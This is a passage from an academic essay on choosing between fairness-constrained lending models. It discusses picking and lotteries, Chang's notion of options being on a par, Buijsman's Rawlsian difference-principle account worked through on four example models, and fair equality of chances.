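People who disagree about justice can also use the same procedure. One director might care most about false positives because defaults ruin borrowers, and another because defaults cost the shareholders money. Both would give the same answer to the last question in the tree. If they had to agree on a theory of justice first, they might never get to choosing a model. Buijsman himself suspects that choosing between abstract moral principles can be harder than choosing between types of error in a specific case, although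 he makes this point against a method that assigns weights to several moral theories.

A more philosophical defence is that sometimes no reason favours one option over another, and in those cases a procedure cannot be faulted for selecting one without giving a reason.

### Picking and lotteries

Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser introduced a distinction between choosing and picking in a 1977 paper. People choose when they take one option because they prefer it to the others. They pick when they are indifferent between the options and so do not decide on the basis of reasons. A shopper who takes one of several identical tins of soup is picking, and it would be silly to demand a reason for taking that tin over the next. In *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit argues that standard decision theory applies mainly to medium-sized decisions, and that very small and very big decisions need separate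 treatment. In *Picking vs. Choosing*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out that picking is easier than choosing, and that it sometimes makes sense for government officials to pick.

The political theorist Peter Stone (2011), in *The Concept of Picking*, argues that picking and choosing are each desirable in the right circumstances but need different kinds of justification. A person justifies a choice by pointing to what is good about the option, but can justify a pick just by showing that the reasons failed to single out an option. Stone (2014), in *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making*, lists three other ways of deciding when this happens, which he calls randomizing, deferring and judging.

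Stone (2008), in *On Fair Lotteries*, recalls that James Watson and Francis Crick tossed a coin to decide the order of their names on their DNA paper. Random selection matters more when several people have equal claims to something only some of them can have, such as a kidney for transplant. A lottery gives each of them the same chance and leaves no room for favouritism. Many philosophers think fairness requires a lottery in such cases, but others doubt that there is any such duty.

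The bank could also use a lottery. Suppose Model 3 did not exist, and the bank assigned each applicant in B to Model 4 with 70% probability and to Model 2 otherwise. On average it would approve 450 repayers and 226 defaulters, almost exactly the figures for Model 3. Gupta and colleagues prove that randomised policies can sometimes achieve trade-offs that no fixed cut-off can, depending on how the costs and benefits are distributed and how the bank defines fairness.

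This lottery affects only the 280 people in B whom Model 4 would approve and Model 2 would refuse. About 36% of them would repay. The bank can hardly tell the better risks among them from the worse, because the repayment rate is 36% for the 195 whom Model 3 would also approve and 35% for the other 85. As far as the bank knows, their claims to a loan are about equal, so giving them equal chances seems fair. But the lottery doesn't determine how many of the 280 should get loans. Someone has to choose a probability of 70% rather than 20%, and that choice is the original trade-off between accuracy and parity.

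### Options that are hard to compare

Reasons can also run out between options that are not equally good. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, imagines someone who tastes lemon sorbet and apple pie and finds neither tastier. If the two were equally tasty, a little whipped cream on the pie would make it tastier than the sorbet. Yet the person can reasonably judge that the cream improves the pie without making it tastier than the sorbet. So the plain pie and the sorbet were not equally tasty.

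Chang argues that two options can be compared even when neither is better and they are not equal. Her reason is that people make hard choices rationally, between careers for instance, and she thinks nobody can choose rationally between options that are truly incomparable. She concludes that there is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". Two options are on a par if they are very different in quality but in the same neighbourhood of value overall.

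Her distinction affects how the bank should decide. If two options are equally good, it is rational to pick either. If they are on a par, Chang thinks a person can commit to one of them by putting their will behind something it offers. A student torn between philosophy and law might commit to the financial security of a legal career, and this commitment creates a new reason to become a lawyer. The student could also drift into law without committing to anything, and Chang does not consider that irrational.

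The bank can apply the whipped-cream test to Models 2 and 4. If it judges that neither is fairer, it can imagine a version of Model 2 that approves five more repayers in B and no more defaulters. If this improved version would still not be fairer than Model 4, the original models were not equally fair, and the bank faces a hard choice. Buijsman describes a tie as having no fairness-based reason to prefer one option. If Chang is right, the lack of such a reason does not show that the options are equally good. They may be on a par, in which case a coin toss would be inappropriate.

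In *Computing Apples and Oranges?*, Sahlgren and Laitinen discuss two proposals that apply this idea to fairness measures. Goodman thinks that some options are on a par with respect to fairness, so nothing in the world settles which measure is correct and "we must commit". Dobbe and his co-authors regard such choices as political because the people affected have different interests and standards. Sahlgren and Laitinen see merit in both proposals, but they warn that treating every trade-off as a hard choice denies that there could be a reason, independent of anyone's commitment, to resolve it in a particular way. For example, fairness might require giving priority to the worst off, and then a bank that committed itself to some other trade-off would be wrong.

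Commitment also suits a student better than a bank. A student who commits to law will live with the result, whereas the bank's commitment mostly affects its applicants. A refused applicant in B has made no such commitment, and it is hard to see why the bank's commitment should count as a reason for them.

*Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* (2025) offers another explanation of why picking can seem wrong in hard cases. It argues that we can have a reason to choose rather than pick, and that this reason may lie in the choice itself, not in any of the options. This is plausible for lending. Even if the reasons did not settle the choice between Models 2 and 4, the decision would still determine whether 280 people get loans, which is a good reason to make it deliberately.

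### Objections and replies

Buijsman objects that the tree supplies no reasons for the answers, and he acknowledges that its designers, Ruf and Detyniecki, don't dispute this. They do not intend the tree to impose a solution, and their online version lets developers record a reason for each answer.

Ruf and Detyniecki (2021), in *Explaining How Your AI System is Fair*, go further and propose publishing the whole path, with the reasons, for the people affected. Their example is an invented rapid test for Covid-19 that has to be fair to people above and below 60. The developer answers yes to the question about ground truth and explains that a slower test can establish with high accuracy who is infected.

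This reply is good but incomplete. A tree with recorded reasons is more than a bare selection procedure, and a critic can see which answer to dispute. However, the answer about Covid-19 is easy to support because it rests on a fact about testing. A bank would have to explain why group B should get a boost, and the tree doesn't prevent it from entering a bad reason. Ruf and Detyniecki also assume that everyone will eventually accept a common tree, but people who disagree about fairness may also disagree about which questions belong in it.

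Buijsman gives more weight to the danger that a bank hoping to widen access to credit will follow the tree to demographic parity and harm the people it meant to help. Some lending simulations support this concern. A defender of the tree can reply that the bank answered the policy question wrongly and should have taken the branch to equal false positive rates. Buijsman accepts this reply as reasonable. People can also misapply a theory of justice, so trees are not unique in allowing such errors.

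But the bank could not discover its error from the tree alone. Recorded reasons help here too, provided the bank later uses them to check whether the measure is achieving what it was chosen for.

Fallah and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues are unlikely to dispute Buijsman's point that the frontier leaves open where to stop, since they leave that decision to policymakers and stakeholders. But they can reply that the calculation makes the decision more precise. Moving from Model 2 to Model 3 means 195 more approvals in B and 55 more mistakes overall. Moving on to Model 4 means another 85 approvals and another 25 mistakes. The bank gets about 3.5 extra approvals per extra mistake in both steps, so if the first is worth taking, the second probably is too, which is why Model 3 is the best choice for so few weights.

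It is much easier to give reasons about approvals and mistakes than about weights of 0.4 and 0.6. The bank can ask how badly a default hurts a borrower, whether refused applicants can get credit elsewhere, and how the difference in repayment rates came about. It can use the frontier to see which answers would change the decision, though not to find the answers themselves.

### When the bank may pick

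Picking is legitimate when the bank has looked for relevant differences between the options and found none. Retraining a model from different random starting points, as Hays and colleagues did, can produce several versions that perform about equally well. If two versions have the same error rates in each group and the bank knows of no other relevant difference, it may toss a coin to choose between them. The two versions might still refuse different people, but the coin toss gives those people equal chances.

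Small differences between models need not rule out picking. Sahlgren and Laitinen describe the philosopher Nien-hê Hsieh's view that some values come in clumps, much as two slightly different essays can both deserve the top grade. A bank could grade its models for fairness and pick among those with the same grade. It would have to justify how coarse the grades are, because with only two grades, models that differ greatly in fairness could count as equal.

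If the bank has weighed the reasons and two quite different models are still on a par, it has to commit to one or let others decide. It can defend either course openly by explaining what it considered and why that did not settle the choice. It would be misleading to say that the formula required the result, because the bank could have obtained the other model by changing a weight.

A near-tie in the scores also does not justify choosing arbitrarily between two models. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the scores of Models 3 and 4 are less than 0.001 apart, yet Model 4 gives loans to 30 more repayers and 55 more defaulters in B. The scores are close only because, at those weights, the gain in parity almost exactly offsets the loss of accuracy. A bank that tossed a coin between the two models would be relying on the weights to judge the models equally good, so it would owe its applicants a reason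 for the weights.

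## The view that one theory of justice should decide: the Rawlsian account

Buijsman proposes taking a single theory of justice and working out what it implies for the choice between models. He found that methods combining several moral theories give guidance too vague for developers to use. He uses the theory of John Rawls, an American philosopher whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) is among the most influential accounts of how a society should distribute benefits and burdens. Buijsman calls this a first step and hopes others will do the same for rival theories.

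### Rawls's principles

Rawls proposed two principles. The second has two parts, which gives three requirements:

- Equal basic liberties: everyone has the same claim to a full set of liberties, such as freedom of speech and the right to vote.
- Fair equality of opportunity: where some positions bring more money or power than others, equally talented and motivated people should have equal prospects of attaining them, whatever their social origin.
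- The difference principle: social and economic inequalities must most benefit the least advantaged.

The list is in order of priority. A society may not restrict free speech to make the poor richer, and it may not reserve the best jobs for the well-born even if the poor would gain from that.

The difference principle is about how much the worst-off have, not how far they are behind everyone else. Suppose one policy leaves the worst-off with 10 units and everyone else with 12, while another leaves the worst-off with 11 and everyone else with 20. The principle favours the second policy because the worst-off have more under it, even though the gap is larger.

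Buijsman explains that inequality can create wealth because rewards encourage innovation, and that under the difference principle the gains should also reach the people at the bottom. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, discusses the reciprocity behind the principle. For Rawls, fair cooperation benefits everyone compared with an equal division. A gain over the present distribution isn't enough, because that distribution may owe a great deal to luck. When cooperation meets this standard, those who have less can see that equal shares would have left them with even less.

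The basic liberties play little part in what follows. *Measuring the right thing*, which Buijsman wrote with Herman Veluwenkamp, describes them as less applicable to hiring or insurance algorithms. They would matter more for a tool like COMPAS if a judge used its scores to decide whom to keep in jail.

### Jobs and education

When an algorithm governs access to offices and positions, as in hiring or university admissions, Buijsman recommends parity measures, usually conditional demographic parity. Conditional demographic parity requires equal rates of positive decisions across groups among people who are alike in some legitimate respect, such as their qualifications.

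Buijsman starts from fair equality of opportunity, which requires that social origin make no difference to a person's chances. A causal measure fits this requirement best, because it tests whether an applicant's background affects the decision. But it needs an accurate model of how background, schooling and test results influence one another. Researchers often have no such model, and the mistakes a wrong one produces are hard to spot. Buijsman therefore falls back on parity. He assumes that talent is equally common in every group, so if opportunities were equal, each group would win positions at the same rate.

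On this view, a gap between groups matters because it is evidence that some people never had a fair chance to develop their talents. This also makes some loss of accuracy acceptable, since a model may correctly predict who will do well at university while mostly reflecting who went to a good school. Equal true positive rates, despite the name "equal opportunity", would not correct for this, because they are based on applicants as they are now.

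Buijsman is inconsistent about natural talent. When he introduces fair equality of opportunity, he lists talent among the "lucky" attributes that should not decide who gets a position, but he later allows it to make a difference, as Rawls does.

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp accept that parity is not sufficient for fairness. A firm that hired by lottery would satisfy demographic parity, but they think this would feel far from fair, because a fair procedure also considers merit. They suggest requiring the model to predict reasonably accurately who will perform well in the job. Buijsman adds a check on absolute welfare. If a parity measure widened the gap between the worst-off and the rest of society, it would not have made opportunities more equal.

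### Loans and diagnoses

For all other decisions, Buijsman applies the difference principle, under which the right choice is the one that leaves the worst-off with the highest absolute welfare. He concludes that developers should focus on the fairness measure connected with the outcome that affects people's welfare most, and that they should give up accuracy for fairness only if the worst-off gain on balance.

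A bank that follows this advice can defend its choice by saying either that it accepted a less accurate model because the worst-off group ended up better off, or that it refused to because the extra mistakes would have hurt that group. There is a limit to what the bank must give up, since a policy that bankrupted it would be unlikely to help the worst-off in the long run.

Buijsman thinks default is the most damaging outcome for a loan applicant, so he recommends equal false positive rates. Following this recommendation would mean choosing Model 2 from the four candidates.

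His other case is an algorithm that diagnoses lung cancer. A false positive may lead to unnecessary chemotherapy, although doctors can reduce this risk by confirming the diagnosis independently before treatment. A false negative may mean many more rounds of tests before anyone finds the disease, and the delay is harmful if the cancer is aggressive. Buijsman expects false negatives to do more harm as long as the algorithm does not make the final diagnosis. He therefore recommends equal false negative rates, which are equivalent to equal true positive rates.

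He admits that this is speculation and that a proper answer would need data on patients' health. But it does show why the same principle can favour different measures in different settings. The principle would also rule out an algorithm that was 99% accurate for well-off patients and no better than chance for the worst-off, even if it made more correct diagnoses in total than the alternatives.

### The lending simulation

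Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked whether fairness measures help the groups they are meant to protect. In their model, a bank sees each applicant's credit score and sets a cutoff for each of two groups. It maximises profit, either freely or subject to demographic parity or equal true positive rates. A borrower who repays gains 75 points on their credit score, and one who defaults loses 150. A refused applicant's score stays the same. The outcome for a group is the change in its average score after one round of lending:

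change in average score = 75 × (share who borrow and repay) − 150 × (share who borrow and default)

As the bank lends to more of a group, the group's average score first rises, because the bank lends to the safest borrowers first. The average peaks when the next borrower has a two-thirds chance of repaying, since the expected gain and loss are then equal. After that it falls, and if the bank keeps lending, the group ends up with a lower average score than if nobody had received a loan, which Liu and colleagues call active harm.

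Demographic parity can lead a bank to go that far because it requires one approval rate for both groups. If the disadvantaged group is small, the bank's profits depend far more on choosing a rate that suits the larger group.

Liu and colleagues then ran the model on the 2003 credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had used, with a population that was 18% Black and 82% white. Demographic parity lowered the Black group's average score when a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, but not when it cost ten times what a repaid loan earned. Neither unconstrained profit-seeking nor equal true positive rates caused active harm in either case.

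This is good evidence that demographic parity can backfire, but not that it usually does. Liu and colleagues found that demographic parity and equal true positive rates can each raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. In some settings, demographic parity helps while equal true positive rates do harm.

Buijsman overstates what the study shows. He writes that simulations have made clear that false positives have the highest impact, but the 150-point penalty is an assumption of the model, not a result. Liu and colleagues also did not test equal false positive rates, so his claim that this measure prevents the harm is his own inference.

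He also describes the harm as long-term, but the model covers only one round. Liu and colleagues chose one round because designers usually review a system after a known period, and because the wider economy might matter more than the bank's decisions over longer periods. *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019) simulated many rounds. Demographic parity harmed the advantaged group at first, but eventually left both groups better off. Whether a policy did well depended on the task and the starting conditions. These results matter for a Rawlsian because, as Buijsman says, the difference principle concerns long-run welfare.

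### The mortgage study

Zou and Khern-am-nuai (2022), in *AI and Housing Discrimination*, trained a model on American mortgage applications from 2019 to predict whether lenders had approved them. Lenders had approved 18% of Black applicants and 40% of others. The model approved only 11% and 28%, which made the disparity worse in relative terms: the rate for Black applicants fell from 45% of the rate for others to 38%. Zou and Khern-am-nuai then retrained it to satisfy demographic parity, with these results for 44,018 Black applicants and 528,308 others:

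| | Ordinary model | Model with parity constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants approved | 4,722 | 12,494 |
| Average loan, Black applicants | $258,250 | $163,820 |
| Other applicants approved | 148,611 | 157,679 |
| Average loan, other applicants | $310,750 | $288,190 |
| False positives, everyone | 4,551 | 21,039 |
| Accuracy, everyone | 87.2% | 84.4% |

Buijsman reports that lending to Black applicants rose by $1,273 million, more than offsetting a fall of $740 million in lending to others. The figure for the fall is correct, but the rise is overstated. Multiplying the number of loans by their average size gives about $1,219 million before and $2,047 million after, a rise of about $827 million. Multiplying the 7,772 extra approvals by the new average gives his figure, but this ignores the drop in the average. (He also gives the old average as $258,280, which is off by $30 but makes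 no real difference.) His conclusion that total lending rose still holds, but only narrowly, since the rise was about $88 million rather than more than $500 million.

Buijsman also says that individual applicants were worse off because the average loan to Black applicants fell by 36%. Zou and Khern-am-nuai make a similar claim. But the model only approves or refuses applications and does not set loan sizes. The average fell because the model approved a different set of applications, including many for smaller sums. If everyone the ordinary model approved had kept their loan, the additional loans would have averaged about $106,000, and nobody would have received less than before.

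The more serious problem is that Buijsman infers from the false positives that many of the newly approved Black applicants, possibly more than half, would end up in debt. The reported accuracy supports his estimate of the number, since it implies that about 57% of approvals for Black applicants were false positives. But the study has no data on defaults. A false positive is an application that the model approved and a lender had refused, and Zou and Khern-am-nuai's main finding about those lenders is that they were biased against Black applicants. Some of the false positives may be people whom a lender wrongly turned away. Zou and Khern-am-nuai themselves suggest that future research should find out which borrowers default. Without that information, the study cannot show whether the parity constraint would have left Black applicants better or worse off, which we need to know to apply the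 difference principle.

### Applying the difference principle to the four models

Suppose that group B is the worst-off group. The four models treat group A identically, so only their effects on B differ. Let one unit of welfare be the benefit of a loan that the borrower repays, and let h be the harm of a default in the same units. Then:

welfare of B = repaid loans − h × defaults

| | Repaid loans | Defaults | Welfare if h = 0.5 | Welfare if h = 1 | Welfare if h = 2 |
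|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 300 | 50 | 275 | 250 | 200 |
| Model 2 | 380 | 100 | 330 | 280 | 180 |
| Model 3 | 450 | 225 | 337.5 | 225 | 0 |
| Model 4 | 480 | 280 | 340 | 200 | −80 |

Moving from Model 1 to Model 2 adds 80 repaid loans and 50 defaults, so it helps B if h is below 80/50, or 1.6. Moving from Model 2 to Model 3 adds 70 repaid loans and 125 defaults, so it helps only if h is below 0.56. Moving from Model 3 to Model 4 helps only if h is below 30/55, or about 0.55. The difference principle therefore selects Model 1 if h is above 1.6, Model 2 if it is between 0.56 and 1.6, Model 3 if it is between about 0.55 and 0.56, and Model 4 if it is below about 0.55.

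Liu and colleagues' figures of 75 and 150 points make h equal to 2. B's average credit score would then rise by 15 points under Model 1 and by 13.5 under Model 2, stay the same under Model 3, and fall by 6 points under Model 4.

The bank can use this result without a precise value of h. If it knows only that a default hurts a borrower at least as much as a repaid loan helps, it can rule out Models 3 and 4. It also knows that it should next find out whether the harm is more than 1.6 times the benefit. By contrast, no fact about borrowers could show that the previous section's weights on accuracy and parity were wrong.

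The theory favours the worst-off, yet here it supports stricter lending, which may surprise some readers. Model 1 refuses 200 people in B who would have repaid. The bank could approve 80 of them by adopting Model 2, but it cannot tell those 80 apart from the 50 who would default, and if h is 2, the 50 would lose more than the 80 would gain. The bank can give this reason to the people it turns away, and it is based on the interests of their own group.

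Model 1 may also be the bank's most profitable option, since the same threshold of 1.6 applies to its own gains and losses. Liu and colleagues assume that a default is proportionally worse for the bank than for the borrower, because the bank can lose the whole loan but earns only interest if it is repaid. They prove that a profit-seeking bank then never causes active harm, though it may lend less than would be best for the group. In the example, the difference principle requires the bank to give up profit to benefit B only if h is below 1.6.

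Much depends on the assumption that refusal does not harm the applicant. Liu and colleagues note that their model can easily include such harm. Suppose a refused applicant who would have repaid loses half as much as a successful borrower gains. With h still at 2, Model 2 now scores 120 and Model 1 scores 100. A bank would therefore need to know what happens to the people it refuses, who might lose a house or turn to a more expensive lender.

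The calculation also affects how the bank should use the Pareto frontier. A frontier drawn on accuracy and the gap in approval rates leaves out Model 1. If h is 2, Model 1 is the best model for the worst-off, and the bank would have discarded it before consulting any theory. The bank can therefore use the frontier to identify its options, as Buijsman recommends, only if it has already applied the theory to choose the objectives. Accuracy is a poor objective here because it gives both kinds of mistake equal weight.

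This assumes that the difference principle is the right one for loans. A loan can pay for a degree or a new business, so a bank might reasonably see lending as part of access to positions. Buijsman's guideline would then be parity, which points to Model 4, the worst of the four for B if h is 2. His check on absolute welfare would presumably stop the bank from adopting that model. But he says it is partly up to organisations to decide which decisions are fundamental to people's access to society, and he thinks healthcare could fall on either side. The theory is least determinate here, and the two answers differ greatly.

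### Why the most harmful error need not be equal

Buijsman claims that false positives do the most harm and so recommends that false positive rates be equal, but the recommendation does not follow from the claim. If defaults hurt people in B, the bank has a reason to keep them low in B, whatever the rate in A. Under Model 1, B's false positive rate is 10%, half of A's. Raising it to 20% to match A's would leave B worse off if h is above 1.6.

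A bank could also equalize the rates by approving more defaulters in A, and a hospital could equalize the share of cancers it misses by missing more of them in rich patients, but neither change would help the worst-off.

Equal false positive rates do not make defaults equally common, although *Measuring the right thing* says that the disparity in defaults disappears when those rates are equal. Under Model 2, the false positive rate is 20% in both groups, but B has 500 would-be defaulters and A has 200, so 100 people default in B and 40 in A.

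Buijsman saw part of the problem in 2023, noting that a bank could minimise false positives by approving hardly anyone. In the later chapter, he and Veluwenkamp concede that Rawls is concerned only with how well off the marginalised group is, not with making false positive rates equal. They still think it "very likely" that equal false positive rates also maximise welfare. If not, they say, the bank should maximise the group's financial position directly.

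"Very likely" is too strong. In the example, equal false positive rates maximise B's welfare only if h is between 0.56 and 1.6, and h is 2 on the figures from the simulation they rely on. The fallback is sound, but it makes the fairness measure unnecessary, because a bank that can tell whether the measure maximises welfare already knows which model does.

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp give two reasons to keep the measures. Developers already have methods for training a model to satisfy a statistical measure, but training one to maximise people's financial position is harder. Tracking the measure also separates the algorithm's effect on people's finances from other influences.

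The first of these reasons is weaker than it looks, because Liu and colleagues describe how a bank could aim at the outcome directly. It would limit how much profit it is willing to lose and maximise the disadvantaged group's average score within that limit. To do this, the bank would use a simple cutoff, approving the share of the group's applicants that is best for the group, or the largest share the limit allows if that is smaller. This is closer to the difference principle than any of the fairness measures, and it includes something like Buijsman's condition that the bank stay solvent. It requires good predictions of how loans affect borrowers, but so does any claim that equal false positive rates are best for them.

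### Who the worst-off are and how to measure their welfare

Treating B as the worst-off group was a simplification. Buijsman treats Black mortgage applicants as the relevant group because they are worse off than other applicants on average, though he admits they are not exactly the worst-off in society. He also wants developers to consider people of low socio-economic status. Research on fairness measures often overlooks them because the field grew out of concern about discrimination by race and gender.

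In the cancer case, the worst off could be either the sickest patients or the poorest members of society. Buijsman chooses the poorest, because Rawls's principle is about people's overall position in society. He adds that treating the sickest first would probably benefit the poor as well.

This choice can leave the bank without an answer. Suppose the poorest people in the area never apply for loans, or most of them are in group A, where all four models make the same decisions. The difference principle would then favour none of the models, at least until the bank looked at the next-worst-off group. Buijsman suggests looking at a broader group in practice, since a focus on society as a whole could hide groups that matter in a particular case. That is sensible, but the difference principle does not determine how broad the group should be, so the bank would have to decide.

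It also matters whether the principle applies to a group or a person. *Who are the least advantaged?* (2006) points out that many readers think the principle gives priority to the single worst-off individual, although Rawls meant the total or average benefit to a group. The sum for group B follows Rawls's meaning. On the individual reading, the worst-off person under every model would be someone who had defaulted, and the bank could avoid that only by lending to nobody.

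Buijsman accepts that no measure of welfare suits every use and that choosing one involves value judgements. Until there is a better measure, he proposes looking at the goods the algorithm distributes, such as loans or health. This works for health but not for loans. Model 4 gives B the most loans, 760, but at h = 2 it also does B the most harm. Buijsman makes the same point when he objects to judging a lending model by the value of its loans and the share of Black applicants it approves. A credit score, as in Liu and colleagues' study, is closer to what he needs, though it leaves out much of what a default does to someone's life.

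He regards the lack of information as the main limitation of his account. Nobody can measure exactly how well off the worst-off are, or predict how an algorithm will affect them over many years. He replies that the bank will make mistakes but will at least know what it should be trying to estimate. This is fair, and the example supports it, since even a rough estimate of h can exclude two of the four models.

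### Whether the principle binds a single bank

Rawls wrote his principles for what he called the basic structure of society. An essay from the Prindle Institute (2026) lists its parts as the constitution, an independent judiciary, legally recognised forms of property, the economic structure and the family. A bank's lending model is not on the list. Rawls thought that if these institutions were just, people and firms could mostly pursue their own aims within the rules.

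Buijsman replies that companies are part of society and shape it a great deal. A society in which only governments cared about the worst-off would not satisfy Rawls's principles, so he thinks whoever distributes benefits and harms should apply them. He accepts that a company may have practical reasons for falling short of them. *Measuring the right thing* simply says that the ideas extend beyond their original setting.

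The reply shows that companies matter to justice, but not that each of them has to apply the difference principle to its own decisions. They might do their part by paying taxes and obeying laws that a government had designed with the worst-off in mind. Rawls's argument for the principle also applies less well to a single bank than to a whole society. He imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing what place they would have in it. They would be cautious because the choice was permanent and could ruin their lives, whereas a bank can replace its model next year. His argument from reciprocity is no easier to apply to a bank, because it compares people's shares with an equal division, and it is unclear what an equal division of loans would be when some loans harm borrowers.

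*If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) argues that applying the difference principle locally is not enough to ensure fairness across society. Suppose that a bank can either give groups A and B 10 units each, or give A 16 and B 8. An employer can either give them 10 each, or give A 8 and B 16. If each chooses the option that gives the most to whichever group gets least from its own decision, both choose equal shares, and each group ends up with 20. If both had chosen the unequal option, each group would have had 24.

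Buijsman can avoid this particular result because he identifies the worst-off by their position in society rather than by how they fare in one decision. If B starts far behind A, the bank and the employer should both do what is best for B. B then gets 10 from the bank and 16 from the employer, the most it can get. But this works only while B remains the worse-off group and the two decisions don't affect each other. In practice the decisions do affect each other, because whether a borrower can repay depends partly on whether employers hire them.

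The principle may apply more plausibly to the law that governs banks. The philosopher Samuel Freeman writes in the *Virginia Law Review* that David Blankfein-Tabachnick and Kevin Kordana hold that Rawls's principles, including the difference principle, should determine the content of private law, such as property and contract law. Freeman has argued for a similar position. A loan is a contract, so a legislator who accepted this view could write lending rules for all banks that benefit the worst-off. The legislator could also consider how lending interacts with wages and welfare benefits, and could require lenders to collect the data on defaults and refusals that a single bank lacks. The sum for group B would stay the same, but the legislator would estimate h instead of the bank.

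## The view that other theories of justice, or several together, should decide

The Rawlsian calculation for group B will not persuade a bank director who rejects the difference principle. Some philosophers offer that director a different principle. Others think the bank should not have to settle which theory of justice is true, and propose ways for it to act without an answer.

### Fair equality of chances

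Any lending model makes mistakes, so some people who deserve a loan will be refused one whatever the bank does. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, want a principle that distinguishes ordinary bad luck from unfairness to a group. Suppose a model approves creditworthy people born on odd dates slightly more often than those born on even dates. The people it wrongly refuses have suffered an injustice, but Loi and colleagues think the procedure could still be fair, because birth dates do not shape how people treat one another across society. In their view, the same difference between Black and white applicants would be unfair because race does shape how people treat one another.

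Their principle uses three variables. J is whatever justifies unequal outcomes, such as need, effort or contribution. U is the benefit or harm a person receives, and G is the person's social group. A procedure satisfies fair equality of chances if, for any two groups g and g′ and every value j,

expected U, given group g and J = j = expected U, given group g′ and J = j

Loi and colleagues argue that people who are equal in whatever justifies unequal outcomes must have equal expectations, whichever group they belong to. They defend this only as a necessary condition of fairness, so a procedure that meets it may be unfair in some other way. A lottery always meets it, even though a lottery for loans would give many of them to people who cannot repay.

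The principle yields different fairness measures depending on J and U. If J is whether an applicant would repay and U is the bank's decision, the principle requires equalized odds, which means that people who would repay must have the same chance of a loan in each group, and so must people who would default. Loi and colleagues apply this version to a city that gives families cash to keep children in school. Only children who would otherwise drop out have a claim to the money, and they should be equally likely to get it whatever their race.

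Swapping the two makes the decision J and the outcome U. The same share of approved applicants must then repay in each group, which is predictive parity, and the same share of refused applicants must be people who would have defaulted. Computer scientists call these two conditions together "sufficiency"; a plainer name is equal predictive values. Loi and colleagues give the example of a company that advises amateur drivers whether it is safe for them to race. On the moral theory they assume, drivers who were told it was safe have a claim to survive that drivers who ignored a warning lack. They admit that they chose this theory because it gives the result they need. Lending may be a better example. If applicants take approval as a sign that they can afford the loan, it should be as reliable a sign in B as in A. Under Model 4 it is not, since 94.7% of approved applicants in A repay, against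 63.2% in B.

The two versions can differ greatly. In an example that Loi and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Robert Long, a grader marks papers by 303 Buddhist and 303 Muslim students. In both groups, two-thirds of the As and two-thirds of the Bs are correct, so predictive values are equal. But the grader gives an A to 300 of the Muslims and only 3 of the Buddhists. Among the students whose papers deserve an A, 200 of 201 Muslims receive one, compared with 2 of 102 Buddhists.

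Critics doubt that every such gap is unfair. Beigang describes an algorithm that makes more mistakes about young people, and so about an ethnic group that happens to be younger. He thinks it may still be fair to that group. Loi and colleagues reply that it is unfair to the group too if the link between age and ethnicity is a lasting feature of the society. This seems right for lending, where a refused applicant is no better off for learning that the cause was her age or her postcode.

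A more serious limitation is that fair equality of chances compares averages. The philosopher John Broome has a stricter requirement, that people with equal claims should each have an equal chance, as in a lottery. Under fair equality of chances, two people in B who would both repay can have very different chances, as long as the average chance for repayers in B matches the average for repayers in A.

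### When no model meets the condition

None of the bank's four models achieves equalized odds or predictive parity, so none satisfies either version of the principle. Since the principle states a necessary condition, it rules out all four models and does not rank them. To use it, the bank needs a rule for models that come close to meeting it.

Baumann and Heitz (2022), in *Group Fairness in Prediction-Based Decision Making*, divide the lower of the two groups' rates by the higher and require the ratio to reach some minimum. The best-known minimum comes from American hiring guidelines, under which the group with the lowest selection rate should be selected at least four-fifths as often as the group with the highest. Each version of fair equality of chances involves two rates, so each model has two ratios, and the table gives the smaller.

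| | Equalized odds | Equal predictive values |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Model 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Model 3 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Model 4 | 0.36 | 0.67 |

Model 2 passes both tests if the minimum ratio is four-fifths and fails both if it is 0.85, although no imperfect model could satisfy both exactly when base rates differ. The ratios also depend on whether the bank compares approvals or refusals. Model 2 approves 76% of repayers in B and 90% in A, a ratio of 0.84, but it refuses 24% in B and 10% in A, a ratio of 0.42. The near-miss rule therefore needs its own justification, which fair equality of chances does not provide. Baumann and Heitz leave the choice of minimum to regulations and to the people with a stake in the decision.

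They also show that the principle covers more measures than Loi and colleagues had claimed. It yields demographic parity if nothing justifies unequal treatment, and equal true positive rates if only people who would repay have a claim. In an application to COMPAS data, they judged that the harm of detaining people who would not reoffend matters most. The most accurate rule detained 35% of African American defendants who would not reoffend and 21% of white defendants who would not. Equalizing these rates brought both to 30% and lowered accuracy only from 66.8% to 66.2%.

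The principle can therefore favour any of the four models, given the right J and U. Loi and colleagues accept this, since they say that the principle always needs a separate account of just outcomes. It translates a theory of justice into a fairness measure. This translation is still useful to a divided board, because two directors who thought they disagreed about statistics may find that they disagree about whether a person who would default has any claim on the bank.

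### Benefits, claims and patterns

Fair equality of chances also assumes that fairness means equality. Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs*, drop that assumption. They ask the bank and representatives of its applicants to settle six matters:

1. how to measure what the bank gains from its decisions
2. how to measure what applicants gain or lose
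3. which groups to compare
4. which people within those groups have equal claims
5. which pattern the benefits should follow
6. how much the bank should sacrifice for fairness

They list four patterns. Egalitarianism makes the groups' benefits as equal as possible. Maximin makes the worst-off group as well off as possible, as the difference principle does. Prioritarianism maximises the total but gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off. Sufficientarianism brings every group up to a minimum. The framework has no place for Robert Nozick's view that a distribution is just if it came about through just acquisitions and transfers, whatever its pattern.

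In their lending example, a repaid loan is worth +10 to the borrower, a default −5, and the refusal of someone who would have repaid −1. The representatives decide that only people who would repay have a claim, and they choose maximin. With these values, repayers in A get an average benefit of 8.9 under each of the bank's models. Repayers in B get 5.6 under Model 1, 7.4 under Model 2, 8.9 under Model 3 and 9.6 under Model 4. The lower of the two groups' averages is therefore highest, at 8.9, under Models 3 and 4.

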